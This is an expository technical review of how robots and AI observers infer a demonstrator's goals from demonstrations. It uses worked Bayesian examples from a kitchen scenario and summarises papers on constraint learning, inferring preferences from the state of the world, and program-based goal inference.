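Motion reasoning assumes that the demonstrator is trying to make her goal clear. This assumption matters most when she could have just nudged a box of crackers out of the way but took it to the shelf instead. The system will tend to conclude that putting it there was part of her goal, but many people who have picked up a box of crackers will put it where crackers go. Huang and colleagues collected their videos for a fixed set of goals, so we can't tell from the results how often ordinary cooks would mislead the system.

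An observer who knows that the demonstrator is tidy can account for this by adjusting the effort assigned to each action. Suppose putting things away satisfies her enough to offset 2 units of effort. The trip to the shelf then effectively takes no more effort than the nudge. Its probability under the smaller goal rises from 0.12 to 0.5, and the likelihood ratio falls from 8.4 to 2. Prior odds of 1 to 4 become 1 to 2, so the observer should still think it more likely that only the bowl matters.

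The system also picks only one explanation for a move, even when both may be true. A demonstrator may want the box of crackers on the shelf and also need it out of the bowl's path. If clearing the path took more effort than reaching the shelf, the system would choose the motion predicate and drop "box on shelf", even though she wanted it. The whole-plan calculation avoids this error because it compares "bowl on stove" with "bowl on stove and box on shelf", and under the larger goal the move can serve both purposes.

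People also move things for reasons other than clearing a path. The demonstrator might have picked up the box to read the cooking instructions or to wipe the table underneath. Neither action clears a path for another object, so the system would treat the case as easy and conclude that she wanted the box on the shelf. The system would need rules in its planning file to recognise other enabling steps, such as using a key to remove a barrier.

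The file also limits which goals the system can infer, since every goal must come from a known list of predicates. The system considers only predicates that become true during a segment, so it can never return one that was true from the start, such as "mug on coaster".

### Enabling steps in newer work

*Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation*, a 2025 survey, still presents motion reasoning as a way to distinguish intended effects from incidental changes. Newer robot systems are better at adapting a demonstration to a new scene, but they don't always need to make that distinction to do so.

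*Cross-Domain Demo-to-Code via Neurosymbolic Counterfactual Reasoning* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model, an AI model that takes images and text, to turn a video into a sequence of symbolic states and actions. A separate program simulates those actions in the new scene and finds the ones that no longer work. The model then proposes steps to add or remove, and the program checks them. In simulated tasks with obstructing objects or changes in what the objects allowed the robot to do, the system completed 87% of low-complexity tasks, 75% of medium ones and 60% of high ones. The best competing system at each level completed 72%, 43% and 28%.

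These are strong results for working out which steps a new scene requires. But the system takes the final state of the demonstration as its goal. If its description of that state includes "box on shelf", the robot will try to put the box on a shelf in the new kitchen. It can skip this step if the box is already there, but it has no way to tell whether the demonstrator cared where the box went.

Zandonati and colleagues come closer to the nudge calculation. Their system compares the demonstrator's plan with alternatives that a planner finds for the same candidate goal. A detour counts as evidence for an additional subgoal only if a more direct plan would otherwise have been best. When they removed this scoring, success in new scenes after three demonstrations fell from 57% to 10%. The tasks involved sorting and tidying, so the result supports comparing alternatives in general more than it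 supports any particular way of handling obstacles.

Some datasets have this ambiguity in their labels. The annotation instructions in *Planning Takes More Than Token Prediction* (2026) require the stated goal of a video to cover every major phase, including preparation, and give "After clearing the workspace, prepare X and serve it at Y" as a pattern. Such a label summarizes the video well, but a model trained on these labels might learn to treat the clearing as part of the goal. *ISO-Bench* (2025) has 764 questions about whether one step of an instructional video depends on another. These test part of what an observer needs to know about the cracker box. However, the human annotator, who rarely made a mistake, was told the goal of the plan, while the observer in the kitchen has to infer it.

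Pan, Wong and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct measurements in *EgoIntent*. They divided 32 first-person videos of everyday activities into 3,014 short steps and labelled each with its immediate goal ("what"), its role in the larger procedure ("why") and the next action. For the cracker box, "what" might be putting the box on the shelf and "why" would be clearing a path to the stove. Each clip stops just before the step's outcome is visible. An AI judge scores answers from 0 to 100 by how closely their meaning matches the label.

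| Scores on 320 steps | What | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Average of three people | 78.3 | 73.1 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.1-Turbo, the best model | 59.7 | 56.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, the best open-weight model | 48.8 | 44.3 |

The models are well behind people on both questions. Pan and colleagues also let four models see the beginning of the next step. This test is more informative about enabling steps, because the reason for moving a box may become clear only when the demonstrator turns to the bowl. Averaged over 508 steps, the score for predicting the next action rose from 39.3 to 52.5, but the score for "why" rose only from 55.2 to 57.5. The extra footage evidently helped the models identify the next action but did little to help them explain the current one, perhaps partly because the purpose of many steps is obvious without seeing what follows.

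Three of the four models also scored higher overall from only the last frame of a clip than from the whole clip in order. One frame of a box near a shelf doesn't show whether the box had been blocking anything, so a model can do fairly well on this benchmark without making the comparison that the cracker box requires. Annotators wrote the labels from the videos, so a high score means agreement with an onlooker's interpretation, which could differ from what the person in the video wanted.

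If the observer can speak to the demonstrator, it is simpler to ask. Costinescu and Burschka (2025), in *Adaptation of Task Goal States from Prior Knowledge*, compare the scene before and after a demonstration, then ask the user questions to determine which variations of the result would be acceptable. Asking would be most useful when the shelf was the only free spot, because the demonstrator would have put the box there under either goal.

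## Targets that were already in place

The demonstrator in the original kitchen wanted the mug on its coaster, where it already was, but she would have acted the same way if she hadn't cared about the mug. The observer had a clue about the cracker box, because she carried it to the shelf instead of nudging it aside. The mug never moved, so the observer has to decide whether it belongs to the goal without that kind of clue.

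### Why a satisfied condition leaves no trace

The cheapest plan for "bowl on stove" leaves the mug on its coaster, so it is also the cheapest plan for "bowl on stove and mug on coaster". If every plan the demonstrator might reasonably choose leaves the mug alone, the noisy-rational rule also gives each plan the same probability under both goals, so

P(behaviour | bowl and mug) / P(behaviour | bowl only) = 1

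An observer who gave the mug a 30% chance of mattering before the demonstration should still give it 30% afterward. Watching the same scene again doesn't help, as with the only cup on the table.

Each object that stays put doubles the number of goals that fit the behaviour equally well. The mug and the tin give four, since a goal can include or leave out a condition for each. If the demonstrator moves one object in a room of forty, there are 2³⁹ such goals, or about 550 billion.

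The sugar tin raises the same problem, but the observer can assume that objects nobody touches don't matter, which is true of most objects in most rooms. The mug is the hardest of the four objects because it matters even though nobody touches it.

An observer who has seen other kitchens knows what coasters are for, which helps. But that knowledge is part of the prior and would be the same whoever was cooking. To learn what this demonstrator wants, the observer needs a situation in which caring about the mug would change what she does, or a reason to connect the mug with objects she did handle.

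### Going out of her way

Suppose the mug stands between the bowl and the stove. Carrying the bowl straight there costs 4 and would knock the mug off its coaster, while going round costs 6. If the demonstrator doesn't care about the mug, the noisy-rational rule with β = 1 gives the detour a probability of

e⁻⁶ / (e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁶) ≈ 0.12

If the mug must stay where it is, the detour is the demonstrator's only option and has a probability of 1. The likelihood ratio is about 8.4, so starting from even odds, the probability that the mug matters rises to 0.89.

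| Straight path | What she does | Probability if the mug doesn't matter | Probability if it must stay | Updated probability that it matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits the mug | Takes the detour | 0.12 | 1 | 0.89 |
| Hits the mug | Goes straight and leaves the mug where it falls | 0.88 | 0 | 0 |
| Clears the mug | Goes straight | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.50 |

The demonstrator may care as much about the mug in the last row as in the first, but she had no chance to show it.

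Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this argument into a general method for finding constraints, meaning things a demonstrator must avoid. They use the same exponential choice rule. Each possible plan has a weight, such as e⁻⁴ for the straight path, and a constraint removes the plans that would violate it. For any demonstration that respects the constraint, the likelihood ratio in its favour is

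total weight of all plans / total weight of the plans that remain

In the kitchen this ratio is (e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁶) / e⁻⁶ ≈ 8.4, as before. A constraint that removes nothing has a ratio of 1. Scobee and Sastry's algorithm looks for the constraint that removes the most probability without ruling out anything a demonstrator did. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) uses an earlier method, which samples paths that would score better than the demonstrated one and infers that each must break some unknown rule. Scobee and Sastry point out that this method leaves open how to rank the rules that could explain the same detour.

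Their ranking can't always settle this either, because "don't knock the mug over" and "don't walk on the wet patch beside the mug" may remove exactly the same paths and so have equal ratios. The method also requires every demonstration to respect a constraint, so if one demonstrator bumps the mug, the method would miss the constraint even though she and everyone else usually avoid the mug.

More basically, a detour shows only that she would rather not disturb the mug. She may not want anyone to fetch it from the draining board, as the robot would have to do in the new kitchen. Seeing her put the mug back on its coaster would be better evidence that she wants it there. Suppose she can also go straight, knock the mug off and replace it, for a total cost of 7. With all three plans available, she does this with probability 0.27 if she wants the mug on its coaster at the end and 0.04 if she doesn't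 care. The ratio, from unrounded figures, is 6.4. The detour now has the same ratio, because a demonstrator who wants the mug on its coaster has two plans that end with it there. But someone worried only about breakages could have picked the mug up and left it on the counter, so returning it to the coaster is stronger evidence of where she wants it.

### Starting with the mug somewhere else

The observer could also watch a second demonstration that begins with the mug on the draining board. Suppose that moving the bowl takes 3 units of effort and moving the mug to its coaster takes another 3. If only the bowl matters, the demonstrator also moves the mug with probability e⁻⁶ / (e⁻³ + e⁻⁶) ≈ 0.05. If the mug belongs on its coaster, she has to move it. Seeing her move it therefore favours the goal that includes the mug by about 21 to 1, which raises that goal's probability from 0.5 to 0.95.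 If she leaves the mug on the draining board and says she has finished, the observer can drop it from the goal.

One such demonstration can show whether each of several objects is a target. If the tin also starts out of place and she puts back only the mug, the observer can distinguish the two objects, which was impossible in the original kitchen. This assumes that she has the same goal both times. For example, she might want dry mugs on coasters but leave a wet one to dry.

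An observer who can choose the starting scene can pick a useful one. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025) describes a learner that does this to infer hidden constraints. It fits a statistical model to the demonstrations so far to estimate where the forbidden region lies and how uncertain that estimate is. It then finds the most uncertain point on the estimated boundary and picks a start and a destination for which the demonstrator's best path should touch the boundary there. In tests with a simulated vehicle, a simulated quadcopter and a real robot arm, it recovered constraints more accurately than a learner that picked starts and destinations at random.

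In the kitchen, this would mean asking the demonstrator to carry the bowl between two points with the mug in the way, so that the observer could compare the straight path with the detour. But Qiu and colleagues' learner finds only what a demonstrator avoids, so it would have the same difficulty with a mug on the draining board.

### General rules

An observer can sometimes learn about an untouched object from other objects of the same kind. Suppose the kitchen has four mugs. One is already on a coaster, and the demonstrator puts the other three on coasters too.

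She may be following a rule, "every mug on a coaster", or she may care about particular mugs, with an even chance for each. The rule predicts that she will move all three with probability 1. If she cares about mugs individually, the probability is 0.5³ = 0.125 (ignoring lapses). The likelihood ratio is 8, so an observer who began with even odds should give the rule a probability of about 0.89. The fourth mug certainly matters under the rule and has an even chance of mattering otherwise, so its probability is

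0.89 × 1 + 0.11 × 0.5 ≈ 0.94

All of this evidence comes from the three mugs she moved. It bears on the fourth only because the observer considered a rule that covers all four. If she had left one of the three in the sink, the rule would be false and the probability for the fourth mug would return to 0.5. The original scene has only one mug, so the observer has no others to generalise from.

*HandMeThat* (2023), a benchmark for robots that help people with household tasks, represents goals in a way that can include objects already in place. Each goal is a logical formula over the objects in the scene, built from templates of household tasks, and a state satisfies the goal if the formula is true in that state. A formula about every mug covers the mugs that are already in place without naming them. Programs can do the same, and Zandonati and colleagues infer goals as programs.

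### Demonstrations meant to teach

A demonstrator who knows someone is learning from her can remove the ambiguity. Before she starts, she can move the mug from its coaster to the draining board, so that the observer will see her put it back. This preparation is informative too, because she would have little reason to move the mug first if it had nothing to do with the lesson.

A demonstrator who can't rearrange the scene can still choose actions that rule out other goals. *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* trains simulated robots to do this with three blocks and 35 possible goals. One of these goals is to have all three blocks close together. When the red and green blocks start out close, that part of the goal is already met, so the demonstrator leaves them untouched.

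The naive teachers learn only to reach each goal. The pedagogical teachers also use Bayes' rule to infer the goal from their own demonstrations, using their policy to calculate how probable each action would be under each goal. They get an extra reward when the most probable goal is the one they were pursuing. After training, the pedagogical teachers correctly inferred their own goals 95.6% of the time, compared with 83.4% for the naive teachers.

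The researchers also tested 500 situations in which a teacher could achieve two goals at once. They counted a situation as ambiguous if the teacher's demonstrations for the two goals achieved the same goals. With naive teachers, 64% of situations were ambiguous, compared with 9% with pedagogical teachers.

The learners also came in two kinds. A literal learner infers the teacher's goal by computing what its own policy would do for each goal. A pragmatic learner does the same, but is also trained to infer its own goals from its own attempts. The table shows how often the learner in each combination identified the teacher's goal.

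| Teacher | Learner | Correct, 100 demonstrations per goal | Correct, 1,000 demonstrations per goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Literal | 30.9% | 75.3% |
| Naive | Pragmatic | 61.3% | 76.0% |
| Pedagogical | Literal | 49.6% | 80.0% |
| Pedagogical | Pragmatic | 69.2% | 84.7% |

With 100 demonstrations per goal, changing the learner helped more than changing the teacher. With 1,000, the pragmatic learner had almost no advantage when the teacher was naive, but the pedagogical teacher still helped both learners. We would expect this if some of the remaining errors came from demonstrations that fit two goals equally well, because more practice can't help the learner tell those goals apart.

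These numbers are encouraging about teaching, but the setting favors the learner. Even the smaller dataset has 3,500 demonstrations across the 35 goals, and the teacher tells the learner whether each guess was right. The results also don't separate out goals with a condition that already held.

Despite its name, the pragmatic learner has no model of the teacher, so it can't infer that a helpful teacher would have separated the red and green blocks if their closeness didn't matter. An observer with such a model would learn something from a mug that a teacher leaves alone. Suppose a teacher who didn't care about the mug would take it off its coaster three times in ten, to show that it was irrelevant. The probability of leaving it in place is then 0.7 if the mug doesn't matter and 1 if it does, so seeing it left there raises the probability that it matters from 0.5 to 0.59.

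In *Pedagogical Demonstrations and Pragmatic Learning in Artificial Tutor-Learner Interactions*, Caselles-Dupré, Chetouani and Sigaud (2022) give a learner a simple version of this ability. A tutor draws two balls from a bucket of mostly purple balls, with some orange and pink ones. Drawing pink then orange, or orange then orange, makes a squeak. Drawing orange then pink makes both a squeak and a beep, so the pedagogical tutor avoids it as a poor way to demonstrate "squeak".

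No draw with a purple ball makes a sound. If, five times in a row, the tutor picks purple less often than the learner expects, the learner infers that purple balls don't help make sounds. The learner did best when it drew such inferences and the tutor was pedagogical. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues acknowledge that this is a toy experiment, and the rule about five draws is specific to it. But it shows a learner using what a tutor doesn't pick, by assuming that the tutor chooses examples to help.

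### Evidence from before the demonstration

The mug was in the kitchen before the recording started, and someone presumably put it on the coaster. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, argue that a robot can learn what people want from how it finds their home, because they have already arranged much of it to suit themselves. If a vase stands unbroken in the middle of a busy room, people have probably been walking round it.

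The objects' starting positions can separate the mug from the tin. Suppose that after a morning's cooking, a mug would be on its coaster with probability 0.95 if the cook cares about this and 0.2 if she doesn't. Finding it there has a likelihood ratio of 4.75, which raises a prior probability of 0.5 to 0.83. A tin might well be standing to one side even if nobody cares where it is. If its probabilities are 0.95 and 0.9, the ratio is 1.06 and the same prior rises only to 0.51. The demonstration still contributes a ratio of 1 for both objects, but the observer can now treat them differently because of where they started.

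Shah and colleagues' algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, works without any demonstration. It receives one state of the world and assumes that a person, Alice, has been acting there for a known number of steps. It then looks for the preferences that make the state most probable:

P(state | preferences) = sum of P(past, state | preferences) over all possible pasts

The preferences are weights on features of the scene, such as the number of broken vases. The algorithm starts with guessed weights, works out how a noisily rational Alice with those weights would behave, and considers every course of action that could have led to the observed state. It then adjusts the weights to make that state more probable, and repeats. The robot combines the inferred weights with its instructions.

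The tests used small grid worlds. In most of them, the robot was told to go to a purple door but was not told about something else Alice wanted. One rival method only followed the instruction. Another also penalised any change from the starting state's features, and a third penalised making other states harder to reach.

| Test | Instruction alone | Penalty for changes | Penalty for lost options | Shah and colleagues' algorithm |
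|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a vase on the way to the door | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Avoid a moving toy train as well | no | no | yes | yes |
| Harvest apples, with no instruction | no | no | no | yes |
| Keep the train supplied with batteries, as instructed | yes | partly | partly | yes |
| Keep the train supplied, without being told | no | no | no | yes |
| Avoid a vase that was never in Alice's way | no | yes | yes | no |

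The penalty for changes failed in the train test because the robot broke the train to stop it moving. The apple test is most like the example of the mug on the draining board, since the robot has to act on the condition instead of just preserving it. The robot saw two apples in a basket that had started empty, inferred that Alice wanted apples there, and went to pick more.

In the last test, the robot broke the vase. Alice had started in the bottom left corner, and no reasonable route from there to her destination went near the vase. The vase would have stayed intact whether or not she cared about it, so the algorithm gave broken vases a weight close to zero. The same is true of the straight path that clears the mug.

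The robot did avoid the vase when Shah and colleagues withheld Alice's starting position and had the algorithm treat every position as equally likely. The vase would have been in her way from some of those positions, so finding it intact looked like evidence that she cared about it. I don't think this solves the problem. The algorithm reached the right answer by counting chances to break the vase that Alice never had, and it would have reached the same answer if she had been indifferent to vases. In the ordinary vase test, the same uncertainty weakened the inference because it added possible histories in which the vase was never at risk.

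The algorithm also needs a reasonable estimate of how long Alice has been acting. If the estimate is too short, she could have done so little that almost any preferences would explain the result. If it is too long, the robot still learns what to avoid, because a vase that survives for longer is stronger evidence of care. But it underestimates what she wants done, because collecting only two apples in a hundred steps implies that she didn't want them much.

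Other limits follow from the assumption that people made the world the way it is. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere, which we want but did not arrange, so the algorithm would not infer that we want it. People also don't always arrange things as they would like. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) mentions Bob, whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it. A mug on the draining board may likewise be there because nobody has had time to put it away.

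If a robot can reach its destination by a paved path or across a pristine carpet, the absence of footprints suggests that people have been avoiding the carpet. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) explains how this kind of inference fits alongside other evidence about what people want. The original algorithm was given the features and rules of each grid world and had to consider every possible past, which is impractical in a real kitchen.

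Lindner and colleagues train neural networks to simulate backwards from the observed state, so the system samples likely pasts instead of listing them all. The system also learns its own features. From a single state of a simulated two-legged "cheetah", it could reproduce some skills, such as balancing on the front leg. The states included the speed of each joint, which makes this easier than working from a photograph. The result shows that the method can handle more complicated physics, but balancing is a very different task from deciding which objects in a kitchen matter.

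They still restrict the form of the preferences. Without that restriction, a system given a single state could reward only that exact state, which would again be copying the end state, including the tin.

### Methods that look only for changes

Many systems build the goal from what changed during a demonstration, so they necessarily leave out the mug. Huang and colleagues' motion reasoning considers only predicates that become true. Costinescu and Burschka's system asks the user only about things that changed. They correctly reason that a demonstration highlights the values that were not as the user wanted, but their reasoning doesn't cover values that were already right.

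In one example, someone pours milk into a bowl. The system asks which of the changed objects matter, and the user chooses the bowl but not the milk carton, which was only used to fill it. The user then says which of the bowl's changed properties matter and how much they may vary. After ten questions, the goal is a liquid container holding between 0.28 and 0.32 litres.

The questions work well for the carton and would work equally well for the cracker box. In the kitchen, however, the system would never ask about the mug. Asking about unchanged objects too would fix this, but Costinescu and Burschka wanted to avoid the tedium of questioning the user about everything. A system could instead limit its questions about unchanged objects to the ones with a reasonable chance of mattering, such as those that look deliberately placed.

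*GoalNet* (Sharma, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) trains a neural network to turn an instruction and a scene into goal predicates. For each step of a human demonstration, the network learns to predict which relations became true and which stopped being true. If the instruction is to move all the fruit to the kitchen and the apple is already there, the training labels for that demonstration won't include the apple.

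This omission is often harmless. The network predicts what to do in the current scene, where the apple does not need to be moved, and other demonstrations may start with the apple elsewhere. The omission becomes a problem if the robot moves the apple out of the kitchen to make room for something, because the predicted goal does not require the planner to put it back.

Inferring the goal from the final state avoids the omission, as long as the description includes objects that didn't move. *RESET* (2026) bases its success test on the final state of a single demonstration and also requires the robot to have released the objects and left them still. But including the mug requires some choice about which objects to describe, and an observer who includes everything would again restore the tin's position.

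### The missing benchmark

Searches of preprints and the wider web found no goal-inference benchmark that varies whether a target is already in place at the start, and none that uses the term "unmet objects". The searches were not exhaustive, so such a benchmark may exist.

Some related tests vary the starting state for other reasons. In *Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models* (2025), a robot has to put all the toys in a box and remove some dirt, and some of the toys may already be in the box. The system has to recognise that those toys need no further work, but it is given the goal, so it doesn't have to infer whether they are part of it.

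*Goal Sets, Not Goal States* (2026), by contrast, uses 700 episodes across seven kinds of goal in its evaluation and rejects sampled goals that are too close to the starting state, because a robot could succeed at those by doing nothing. This filter is sensible when testing whether a robot can reach a goal. If a test of goal inference applied a similar filter to each condition separately, it would remove every untouched target.

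*The Imitator Game* (Zhou, Cai and colleagues, 2026) comes closer, because its robots have to work out the task from a video of a person. The benchmark has more than 20,000 paired human and robot episodes and four levels of difference between the person's scene and the robot's. The scenes match at the first level. The second changes the layout, the third replaces objects with others of the same kind, and the fourth requires a different kind of object, such as a tap instead of a teapot to fill a cup. Nine models performed about equally well on the first three levels and much worse on the fourth. None succeeded on more than 13% of unfamiliar tasks without further training.

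The second level could include the mug, which the person in the video would leave on its coaster and the robot would find on the draining board. But the levels are defined by changes in layout, appearance and function, so a good score at the second level doesn't show that a model can infer an untouched target. A fair test would also need evidence in the video of whether the mug's position is part of the goal, such as the person taking a detour round it. Without that, leaving the mug on the draining board may be just as well reasoned as putting it back.

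## Finding the goal when no list of candidates is given

The calculations so far compared a few given goals, such as "bowl on stove" and "bowl in sink". An observer who walks into a kitchen has to think of the candidate goals herself, and a goal that never occurs to her gets no probability, however well it fits what she sees.

### Counting the possibilities

Suppose a kitchen has six places where things can go. A goal can require an object to be in one of the six or leave its location unspecified, which gives seven options per object. With four objects there are 7⁴ − 1 = 2,400 possible goals, and with ten there are about 282 million. Ramírez and Geffner's method calls a planner twice per goal, so at one second per call, evaluating every goal for ten objects would take nearly 18 years.

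The observer could save most of that time by first rejecting every goal that is false when the demonstrator stops. That would leave only 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 goals, and planning for them would take 34 minutes. But people's goals involve more than places. If the objects' left-to-right order might also matter, each of the 45 pairs adds another true fact. That makes 55 facts, which can form 2⁵⁵ − 1 sets, or about 36 quadrillion. Many of these sets amount to the same goal, but the list is still far too long, and it doesn't include rules such as "every mug on a coaster".

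The instructions for a survey by Zandonati and colleagues show how many rules can fit one short clip. In the clip, someone moves a blue box out of the top right corner of a table and puts a red circle there. The instructions list ten possible explanations, including "move the red circle", "move the red objects" and "move the circles" to that corner. If the next table has a red triangle and a green circle, someone following the first rule would move neither, someone following the second would move the triangle, and someone following the third would move the circle. In another explanation, moving the blue box is part of the task, which raises the same problem as the cracker box.

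### Guessing a goal and then checking it

People infer goals without a list of candidates every day, and *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) studies how. In its game, Block Words, an agent stacks lettered blocks to spell a word, and viewers try to guess the word. The viewers knew only that it was an English word of three to eight letters. The 9 to 11 blocks in each scene could spell between 145 and 807 words.

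After each move, their model of the viewers guesses words by completing the letters stacked so far, much as a phone completes a half-typed word. It then uses inverse planning to work out how sensible the agent's moves would be for each guess, and drops the guesses that do badly. Suppose the agent puts "i" on top of "n" and "k", which makes "pink" an obvious guess. If the agent then puts "t" on top of the "p", the stacked letters still suggest "pink", but someone spelling that word would not have covered the block she needed next.

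The model also corrects for guesses that come to mind too easily. Suppose someone boils a kettle, and 80 of an observer's 100 guesses are "tea" and 10 are "hot-water bottle". Suppose the prior times the likelihood is 0.2 for tea and 0.1 for the bottle, so tea is twice as probable. The model divides each product by the fraction of guesses that name that goal. Each tea guess has a weight of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25, and each bottle guess has a weight of 0.1 / 0.1 = 1. The total weights are 20 for tea and 10 for the bottle, which matches the correct two-to-one ratio.

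A hundred people each watched 8 of 16 scenes. In some scenes, the obvious completions did not fit the agent's moves. In others, the first moves suggested a word but turned out only to free other blocks. The table shows how closely each model's guesses overlapped with people's, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Method | Overlap with people's guesses |
|---|---|
| Guessing and checking | 0.33–0.36 |
| Guessing only | 0.30–0.32 |
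| Checking every possible word | 0.31 |
| One half of the people compared with the other | 0.44 |

The lead for guessing and checking is small, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues chose the model's settings to match the same people. The scenes with senseless completions are better evidence. People were considerably more accurate there than the method that only guesses, so they must have been checking whether the agent's moves made sense. The version of the model that best matched people kept only two guesses at a time. People were also slow to give up a wrong guess. In one scene, they still favoured "atom" and "custom" after the agent's early moves had misled them.

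Inferring the goal is easier in Block Words than in the kitchen because a dictionary determines which blocks belong together. If "n" and "k" are already stacked when the game begins, the guess "pink" includes them even though nobody has touched them. The kitchen has no equivalent of a dictionary for determining that "bowl on stove" is incomplete without "mug on coaster".

### Goals as programs

A dictionary doesn't help when people make up their own goals. *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (2024) represents such a goal as a program that scores a record of behaviour by its progress towards the goal. *Goal Inference using Reward-Producing Programs in a Novel Physics Environment* (Davidson, Todd and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an observer could use these programs as hypotheses about what someone is trying to do.

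The participants played a computer game in which they launched a ball into a scene with bins, conveyor belts and portals. They invented 394 goals. One player gave 10 points for landing the ball in a basket and 2 for breaking a box. Another gave 5 points for passing over the conveyor belts without touching a portal, 10 for landing in the top bin, and minus 5 for hitting the portal.

The programs specify whether a condition has to hold at some moment, at the end, or in sequence with other conditions. This would be useful in the kitchen, because "box on shelf at the end" and "box out of the way while the bowl moves" are different programs even though the same demonstration satisfies both.

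The method infers a player's goal by scoring all 36,000 combinations of power and angle under each candidate goal. It smooths the scores so that a near miss gets some credit, then converts them into probabilities with a noisy-rational rule. The best candidate is the one that makes the player's shots most probable. When the method chose among two to eight goals that people had invented for the same scene, it was right more often than chance in every test.

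This is good evidence that programs can serve as hypotheses, but it doesn't show how to find them. The candidates came from a list and had equal priors, and Davidson and colleagues leave the task of writing new programs from demonstrations to future work. Trying every action is also impossible in a kitchen.

### Rational Inverse Reasoning

Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling's system, Rational Inverse Reasoning, does write its own programs. It works from one to three demonstrations in six steps.

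1. **Describe the scene.** The system converts each demonstration into a list of objects and the relations between them at each moment, such as on(mug, coaster).
2. **Propose programs.** A vision-language model writes several short programs. Each takes the objects in a scene and returns conditions to achieve, in a set order if necessary, along with any constraints to respect on the way.
3. **Check the demonstration.** If the demonstration doesn't satisfy the conditions that a program returns, the program's likelihood is zero.
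4. **Compare plans.** A planner finds other ways to satisfy the same conditions. The program scores well if the demonstrator's plan was a sensible choice among them.
5. **Score specificity.** A condition earns more credit if the demonstrator would have been unlikely to satisfy it by accident.
6. **Revise.** The vision-language model receives the programs with their scores and the planner's diagnosis of what went wrong, then writes new ones. The best programs stay in the pool.

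The system usually runs three rounds, then picks the program with the highest score. In one tidying task, an early program put the utensils in a cup before putting the other items in a bowl. The demonstrator had done these in the reverse order, so the program scored zero and the planner reported which stage was out of order.

Step 4 compares plans by how easily each could go wrong as well as by the cost of its best execution. Suppose the planner samples ten ways to carry out each of two plans. All ten work for the first plan, at a cost of 5 each, but only one works for the second, at a cost of 4. With β = 1, the first plan has an effective cost of 5 and the second has 4 + ln 10 ≈ 6.3. The system therefore predicts that a demonstrator will choose the first plan, as most people carrying a full bowl probably would.

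Step 3 is strict, so if a demonstrator holds a mug over a coaster but puts it down somewhere else, the system can't infer that she wanted it on the coaster. It would therefore fail Meltzoff's test with the loop and the prong, which most 18-month-olds passed. The smoothing in Davidson's method is one way to count such attempts as partial evidence of the goal. Zandonati and colleagues accept the restriction because it makes the check fast. Their system can still infer the goal when a demonstrator first puts the mug in the wrong place and then corrects herself.

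### What specificity can and can't detect

Specificity needs its own score because some conditions take little effort to satisfy deliberately but are rarely satisfied by accident. Zandonati and colleagues give the example of someone who keeps a mug upright while moving it to a coaster. Keeping it upright may take almost no extra effort, so comparing effort would not reveal that she meant to do it. But if she had only cared about where the mug ended up, it would probably have tilted at some point.

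The system samples ordinary executions of a weaker goal and estimates the share, r, that also satisfy the added condition, giving more weight to more efficient executions. Adding the condition then multiplies the program's likelihood by 1/r. Scobee and Sastry's method for finding constraints uses the same kind of ratio.

The table applies this to the kitchen, using invented shares. Each row adds one condition to "bowl on stove", and the last column is calculated from even starting odds.

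| Added condition | Share of ordinary executions that satisfy it | Factor (1/r) | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl stays level on the way | 2% | 50 | 0.98 |
| Bowl goes on the back left ring | 25% | 4 | 0.80 |
| Mug stays on its coaster, directly in the bowl's path | 40% | 2.5 | 0.71 |
| Mug stays on its coaster, out of the way | 99% | 1.01 | 0.50 |
| Tin stays to one side | 99% | 1.01 | 0.50 |

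The last two rows show the original kitchen. Nearly every way of moving the bowl leaves the mug and the tin undisturbed, so including either in the goal adds almost no specificity. This follows from the earlier result that a satisfied condition can't be detected from behaviour, and better sampling wouldn't change it. The feedback to the vision-language model can also include a note that a program's ratio is close to 1, which could make the model less likely to keep such a condition.

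When specificity doesn't settle which program is right, length can. Zandonati and colleagues allow for a prior that favours shorter programs, and they ask for brevity in their prompt for the two-dimensional tasks. If the only mug in the kitchen is already on its coaster, mentioning it makes the program longer for almost no gain in likelihood, so a preference for brevity favours leaving this untouched target out of the goal. If the demonstrator puts three mugs on coasters and a fourth is already on one, the same preference favours including the fourth, because "every mug on a coaster" is shorter than a rule that excludes it.

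Favoring specific goals can also favor coincidences. Suppose the bowl's handle ends up within 10 degrees of pointing at the window. Only 20 / 360, or about 6%, of random placements would do that, so "handle towards the window" would gain a factor of 18. A second demonstration in which the handle points elsewhere would rule out the condition. With only one demonstration, the observer has to rely on a prior that people seldom care which way handles point.

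### Tests on a simulated table and a robot arm

Zandonati and colleagues built 35 tasks in which an agent slides coloured shapes around a flat table. The 25 spatial tasks include moving every red object to the bottom left corner. The 10 algorithmic tasks have more complex rules, such as moving the circles to the top right if there is a triangle and moving the boxes there otherwise. The researchers tested each inferred program in new scenes with different objects and positions. For comparison, they had the same vision-language model write and revise programs without the planner's scores, but still gave it the scene description and a list of possible plans.

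| Tasks | Demonstrations | Success with the planner's scores | Success without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 1 | 30% | 19% |
| Spatial | 3 | 59% | 22% |
| Algorithmic | 3 | 24% | 14% |

On the spatial tasks, two extra demonstrations nearly doubled the success rate with scoring but hardly helped without it. We would expect this if the language model was already producing reasonable guesses but couldn't pick out the one that fitted all three demonstrations. The 10-point gap on the algorithmic tasks could be chance, because each of the two figures has a standard error of about 4 percentage points.

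People found these tasks hard too. In the survey, 24 people described each task in their own words after one demonstration and again after three. Zandonati and colleagues excluded one person who had misunderstood the instructions. A language model judged whether the descriptions matched the true rules, and human checkers reviewed its judgements. After three demonstrations, the system identified the rule more often than people did after one. But it needed five guesses to match people's single answers, so it was better at including the right rule among its guesses than at choosing it.

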